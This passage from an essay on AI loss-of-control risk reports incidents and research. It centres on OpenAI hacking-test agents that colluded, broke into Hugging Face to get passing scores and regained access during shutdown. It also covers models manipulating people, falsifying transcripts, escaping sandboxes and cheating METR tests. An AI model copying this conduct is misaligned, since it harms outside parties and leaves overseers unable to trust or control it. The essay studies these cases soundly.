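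Some newer work avoids the problem with anecdotes by using controls. OpenAI's experiment on Astra compared matched tasks that differed only in their framing, a control that a story about a swan lacks. The problem of theory remains, because OpenAI measured a gap but couldn't explain why the model produced it.

### Encouraging results

Other experiments suggest that developers can repair many of these faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a 2026 paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes an experiment in which AI systems proposed training methods and data to correct ten known failures in another model, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk it out of its rules. Each proposal had to improve several safety tests at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten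 failures. The improvement carried over to a test the systems hadn't trained on, to long conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The paper also compared the machines with 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same tests. The best automated methods did better. Giving the machines the humans' ideas to start from didn't help. The comparison somewhat favors the machines, because the people had one attempt each and were compared with the best of the automated methods.

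All ten failures already had public tests, so the systems could measure whether a change had worked. People who fear loss of control worry most about failures that no test detects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, such as judging whether the evidence for a system's safety is complete. Automated research on those tasks could contain mistakes that neither people nor machines notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a system they hadn't aligned. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the first concerns faults that people can already measure.

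Anthropic also rates the danger from its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the test report issued with those models on 1 September, raised the rating for the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents over the summer. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". The rating was still "low" in November for Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, and thezvi tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

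Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains the reasoning behind the word "low". It argues that the models probably can't do much in secret, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that existing safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if it had. The report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. It gives no number for "low", so the rating can't be used in a calculation like Carlsmith's.

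Outside reviewers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have checked this reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

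Good test results are hard to interpret for two further reasons. First, models are getting better at recognising tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Second, small tests seldom catch rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a company that runs the model a million times should expect about 100 cases. In November, Anthropic said of its own field that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

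### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the break-in, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

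OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It used closed environments and left out some of the usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, and at least one saw what the others were doing, judged it malicious and stayed out.

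The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

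The agents don't seem to have wanted to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. The trouble began with tasks that had mistakenly been made impossible. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up in the messages as one that a model had solved.

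Agents that were stuck looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The investigators think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. On either account, they were trying to get a passing score rather than make the honest attempt OpenAI wanted. Many joined the attack after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

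OpenAI reviewed its records and found that training had rewarded agents for similar cheating before the incident. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent accessed the original, copied it and received full credit, which made later cheating more likely. During one training run that helped produce the main model in the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often. This is strong evidence for the argument's second premise, that training doesn't reliably determine which goals a system pursues.

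### Detection and shutdown

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
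| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests begin exchanging messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its test systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain the agents |
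| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident to the public |

The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the attack ended. In early July, managers responsible for detecting such incidents hadn't understood that agents were communicating or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

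Regaining control took days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model recovered administrator access to an internal service using material that earlier agents had left behind, and then took over more of OpenAI's own systems. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding part of the infrastructure from scratch. By 23 July they had reported that every copy of the main model's family was shut down, but they later found another and stopped it on 29 July.

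Still, the shutdown worked, and neither account describes agents fighting the people who stopped them. Some agents did try to deceive. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but the agents aimed these at the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

The outside investigation also had limits. The three investigators, who took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. This was more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

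### Other incidents

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which models doing hacking exercises attacked real targets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises all four. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop the exercise and failed, then got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information. Opus 4.7 confused a fictional target with a real business of a similar name, downloaded its user data and deleted records. An internal research model compromised several unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real computers installed.

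Anthropic had instructed these models to attack and had mistakenly connected them to the internet, so they didn't escape, and the cases are better evidence of harm than of unintended goals. They also show how little room for error there is when testing a model that can break into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, less serious cases in October. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, and in others it accessed data without the required payment or authorisation. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

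The UK AI Security Institute found in August that models in its tests tried to manipulate people to get results. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Hindustan Times. Profile.ru's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, says the targets included real people. Neither model had orders to deceive anyone outside the test, so these actions are more direct evidence about unintended goals than Anthropic's accidents are.

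Hindustan Times also mentions ROME, an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. In December 2025, researchers noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The case resembles the resource gathering that instrumental convergence predicts, though a single episode could have many causes.

More disclosures followed the attack. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch in September. On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of safety training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions.

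Incident totals are harder to interpret than single cases. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has funding from the UK institute, counted an average of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. According to Profile.ru, it collects them from users' posts on the social network X and counts signs of deliberate deception, manipulation or rule-breaking. The July news about Hugging Face would have led people to post more such stories even if incidents had not become more common. The incidents also vary greatly in importance. In Australia, a personal AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its owner, then apologised but couldn't put the stranger back.

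Other incident totals have similar problems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that figure. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks, according to Inc. Russia. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* mentions tens of thousands of incidents in its headline, but notes that some were deliberate attempts to provoke a model into breaking its rules. It also reports that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed environment in 1.5% of test runs, compared with 25% for Anthropic's Mythos model. That is a large improvement if the two tests were alike.

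### Warning or faulty security

Russell told an audience in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening". He said these events had so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. OpenAI has also used the phrase "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Several companies paused some of their work.

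Whether Russell is right about "loss of control" depends partly on the definition. Hindustan Times uses the term for any action outside a system's intended rules or oversight that makes it difficult for operators to stop, steer or reverse what the system does. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition but not the narrower one, in which people have no clear way to regain control, because OpenAI regained it within days of noticing.

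Security specialists tend to explain the breach in more ordinary terms. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. On this reading, the breach was predictable, because OpenAI gave strong hacking tools to thousands of programs, set some of them impossible problems, switched off safeguards and missed several alarms. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ordinary customers' agents use, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer from its products would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

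Weak security largely explains how the agents got out, but much less about why so many of them were trying to. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have learned to treat any obstacle to a passing score as something to get round. OpenAI calls the case an "outlier scenario", yet its own records show that the same habits grew during training, before the rare combination of events in July. According to CyberScoop's summary, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, which seems right.

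The warning reading is also incomplete, because an agent that cheats on a test when nobody stops it may still accept being stopped. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the step from such cheating to resisting human control. The July evidence doesn't show whether these agents would take that step, because they had no realistic chance of winning a fight with OpenAI's staff and no obvious reason to start one. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned repairs address the causes. Answering those questions would help settle the dispute more than seeing another break-in of the same kind.

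### The missing case

The main cases compare as follows on the four conditions.

| Case | Unintended goal | Resisted correction | Serious harm | People couldn't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test, 2025 | Partly, since researchers supplied the goal | Yes, in a staged scene | Only to invented people | Not tested |
| Astra on safety research | Unclear | Possibly, through poor work | Slower research | No |
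| Hugging Face attack | Yes, a passing score by any means | No sign of fighting the shutdown | Yes, to real companies | No |
| Anthropic's four breaches | Mostly not, since the exercise was to attack | No sign of it | Yes, on a smaller scale | No |

No published incident up to early December 2026 fills the last column. That would require something like a system that kept running on computers its developers couldn't reach, after they had tried and failed to stop it. No incident has killed people on a large scale either.

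The absence of such a case is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI would escape control. Suppose also that today's weaker systems had a 2% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster by now if superhuman AI would escape control, and no chance otherwise. The lack of such a disaster should then lower the estimate only to 49.5%. The Hugging Face attack could change the estimate more. If such an attack had an 80% chance of happening by now in the dangerous case and a 40% chance in the safe one, it should raise a 50% estimate to 67%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks careless security would have led to the attack in either case shouldn't change their estimate because of it.

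People also have to notice a loss of control before they can count it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that methods for detecting it haven't kept pace with what AI systems can do.

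## How much time there may be

The urgency of the control problem depends partly on how the time left before superhuman AI arrives (the lead time) compares with the time needed to prepare. Preparing means finding a reliable method of control and getting every company that could build such a system to adopt it. Nobody knows how long either period is, but a simple example shows how they interact.

Suppose superhuman AI is equally likely to arrive in 2035, 2045 or 2055, and a working method of controlling it is equally likely to be in use from 2030, 2040 or 2050. If the two dates are independent, there are nine equally likely pairs. AI arrives first in three of them, because 2035 comes before 2040 and 2050, and 2045 comes before 2050.

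| Case | AI arrives | Control is ready | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2035, 2045 or 2055 | 2030, 2040 or 2050 | 3 in 9 (33%) |
| AI comes seven years sooner | 2028, 2038 or 2048 | 2030, 2040 or 2050 | 6 in 9 (67%) |
| Control comes ten years later | 2035, 2045 or 2055 | 2040, 2050 or 2060 | 6 in 9 (67%) |

Losing seven years of lead time doubles the chance that AI arrives first, and so does a ten-year delay in preparing. In reality the two dates affect each other, since better AI could also speed up safety research.

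Researchers know much more about how soon advanced AI may arrive than about how long it will take to prepare for it. They have measured AI progress for years, but nobody has a measure of how much of the control problem is solved. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is not close to aligning a superintelligence suggests that preparation will take a long time, but not how long.

### Progress in hours of human work

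The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds the point where that chance is 50%. A 12-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

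*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In June, Anthropic estimated the doubling time at about four months.

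The choice of doubling time matters a great deal. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month or a working year on these dates:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Growing from 5 hours to 66 takes nearly four doublings, or about 15 months at four months each.

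METR has also run short of hard tasks. As The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The tendency to get round rules, which makes AI hard to control, also makes its progress hard to measure. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that in one task the model hid code in its practice submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted the expected answer.

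In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on work that a computer can check, but they are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving at tasks that need judgement too, since METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

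Critics doubt that the time horizon means much. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says the tasks are contrived and the estimates of how long they take humans come from a small, biased sample. METR itself acknowledges that real jobs, unlike its tasks, often involve other people or scarce resources. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 to reading the trend as proof that AGI would arrive within five years. These critics are right that no point on the graph marks the arrival of superhuman AI. A system could finish a year's worth of programming in one go and still be poor at deciding what to program. But an unrealistic test can still show growth if every model takes it, and the growth on this one has been very fast.

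### The pace inside the companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests on one scale, so harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Among published models, the best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. The points have no everyday meaning, so the index is better for judging whether progress is speeding up than for judging how far there is to go.

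Companies also have models that they haven't released. METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

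Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

The finding went beyond what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

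Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The cuts are a sensible precaution if the finding is right, but they leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

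The published part of the evidence is open to dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic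 let it publish.

If superhuman AI were ten years away at the old pace, it would take about seven years if progress were steadily 1.4 times as fast, five years if it were twice as fast, and a little over three years if it were three times as fast. The size of the speed-up therefore matters, but every estimate in the dispute shortens the lead time, provided that the gains carry over from checkable tasks to everything else.

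Other figures sound more dramatic. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) says that Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's newest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in May, it objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic had framed the questions.

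Even if the answer of 12 is accurate, the work as a whole may be going only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, of METR, argues that work other than coding can become a bottleneck. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to coding, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

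OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which does tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 18 November it reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set of tasks.

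Some experiments have found only small gains from AI doing AI research. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 and that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The contest was a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements, but frontier research often has the same difficulty.

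In a September paper, Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. A loop sustains itself if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one at least as quickly. METR's estimate doesn't contradict this, because people using better tools can double the pace of research without setting off such a loop. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

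### Forecasts that differ by decades

The main forecasts concern different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, in the scenario | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system that passes a two-hour conversation test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
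| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | The same | 2050 |

*AI 2027* is a single story, and its authors' median dates were later than those in the story. The Metaculus dates are medians of forecasts from about 1,800 or 1,900 people on each question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of prediction.

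The institute's dates assume that the event happens before 2100. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, so a date of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it happens by then. The Metaculus and institute forecasts are also compatible, since an AI could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. "Every" is a demanding condition, because one occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the date.

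Definitions explain only part of the gap. People who expect advanced AI soon put more weight on trends. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. People who expect it later expect obstacles such as limits on chips or data, or work whose quality nobody can judge quickly. METR's November results on judgement partly support them, since training by reward works best where a computer can mark the answer. But forecasters who expect slower progress have a poor recent record. The institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

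Some specialists expected superintelligence sooner after reading METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year. Both work at Redwood Research and were already worried about AI, so their change of mind is less surprising than a sceptic's would be. Greenblatt's is still notable because he had made a specific prediction and admitted that it had failed.

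### Does a distant date justify waiting?

Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars depends on the assumption that a remote problem can wait. In the example at the start of this section, AI would not arrive before 2035, yet delaying preparation by ten years doubled the chance that AI would arrive before preparation was finished. Waiting is safe only if preparation would take much less time than remains before AI arrives, or if work done now would be useless.

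Some critics think early work on controlling AI would be useless, as LeCun suggested when he compared it to working on aircraft safety in 1925. If they are right, starting ten years later would not delay a solution.

Some early safety research has carried over to very different systems, though. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which one looked better. A program learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on those predictions. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. Five years later OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, a language model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described how a system might exploit faults in its reward instead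 of doing its task, as OpenAI's agents did a decade later.

These successes show that work on early designs can be useful, but not that most of it will be. Some of the mathematical work of the 2010s, about idealised agents with precisely written goals, has had little influence on how companies train models. The method used to teach the backflip also had drawbacks. It made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which probably brought more money into AI and shortened the lead time, and it rewards what people approve of, which can teach a model to flatter them.

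The best early work will therefore probably address problems that don't depend on a particular design, such as how to check a system that knows more than the people checking it. Researchers can also study capable agents now, which weakens the case for waiting even if one accepts the institute's date of 2050.

### Does a near date justify emergency measures?

An early arrival date doesn't by itself justify emergency measures either, because someone could expect superhuman AI next year and still think that developers will control it easily. Emergency measures are justified only if there is also a serious chance of losing control and the measures would work in time. If superhuman AI came in 2028 and the best conceivable research programme on controlling it took until 2030, more money for that programme wouldn't help unless people also delayed the AI.

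Forecasts of near dates can also be wrong. Shlegeris's estimate leaves a two in three chance that a year will pass without superintelligence. A government that had closed an industry because of his forecast would then have to justify its decision, and people might not listen to its next warning. Measures such as better security and outside inspection avoid this problem because they would be worth having even if superintelligence came later than forecast. If the danger is real, a one in three chance is more than enough to justify them.

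A short lead time also leaves less room for mistakes about how far AI has advanced. Anthropic had decided in advance that an AI-driven doubling of its research pace would call for stronger security and closer monitoring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this line. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic acknowledged crossing it only in a November filing for its sale of shares, and said it was still evaluating the implications. The horizon has recently doubled in about four months, the time between mid-July and that filing.

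## How likely experts and forecasters think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rely on people's judgement, whereas astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Its main question on the subject is how likely advances in AI are to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People could be disempowered in this sense and still survive, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone.

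AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 sets of answers.

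| Round | Answers analysed | Response rate | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 51% |

The medians are for the main question. The 48% comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the last 51% pools three versions of the main question.

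The means were 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in December 2024, higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, for example, have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave 5% as the mean for 2023.

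The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of people change their minds. The newest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they can't reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

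Researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. In December 2024, a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field "can't agree on anything".

### How the wording changes the answer

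In 2023, AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of the main question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the results for the first version, which about half of the researchers received.

| What AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment through | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
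| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such a disaster, so the third probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median for the third version was twice the median for the first. Different people answered each version, so the answers were inconsistent only across the group. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The wording is therefore most likely to have raised the figure that bears most directly on the control problem.

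AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses that the versions of the question got similar answers, since every median was at least 5%. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether researchers consider the danger negligible. But a twofold difference matters to anyone using one of these figures to calculate expected loss.

AI Impacts also asks researchers about the danger less directly. It asks them to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that 37.8% of researchers gave at least 10% to the worst outcome. When the question was about extinction or disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave a probability that high. The share may have been lower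 for the first question because dividing the 100% reminded people that good outcomes are possible.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The effects can be much larger for dates. In December 2024, researchers gave 2042 as the date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

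Tegmark's claim that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction goes beyond the 2022 survey data. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which supports his "half", and that a quarter gave it no chance. But the question mentioned extinction only as an example, so some of the 48% may have had a milder disaster in mind. The median answer to a question about losing control of AI was 10%, but only 162 people answered it, and they too could count disempowerment as well as extinction. The survey also covers only the 17% of researchers who replied.

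### Who answers

A low response rate matters if worried people are more likely to reply. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round, one reader argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts took steps to prevent this. The same reader accepted that people who started the survey didn't seem to skip particular questions because they were unconcerned, but this doesn't show whether unconcerned researchers were less likely to start it.

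In the December 2024 survey, 51% of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance that AI would end or permanently subjugate humanity. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their share of everyone invited would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but even 26% would be a remarkable share of a profession to see that much risk in its own product.

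AI Impacts thinks the sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. It isn't clear whether including more of these people would raise the figures, because they know the newest models best but have also chosen to build them.

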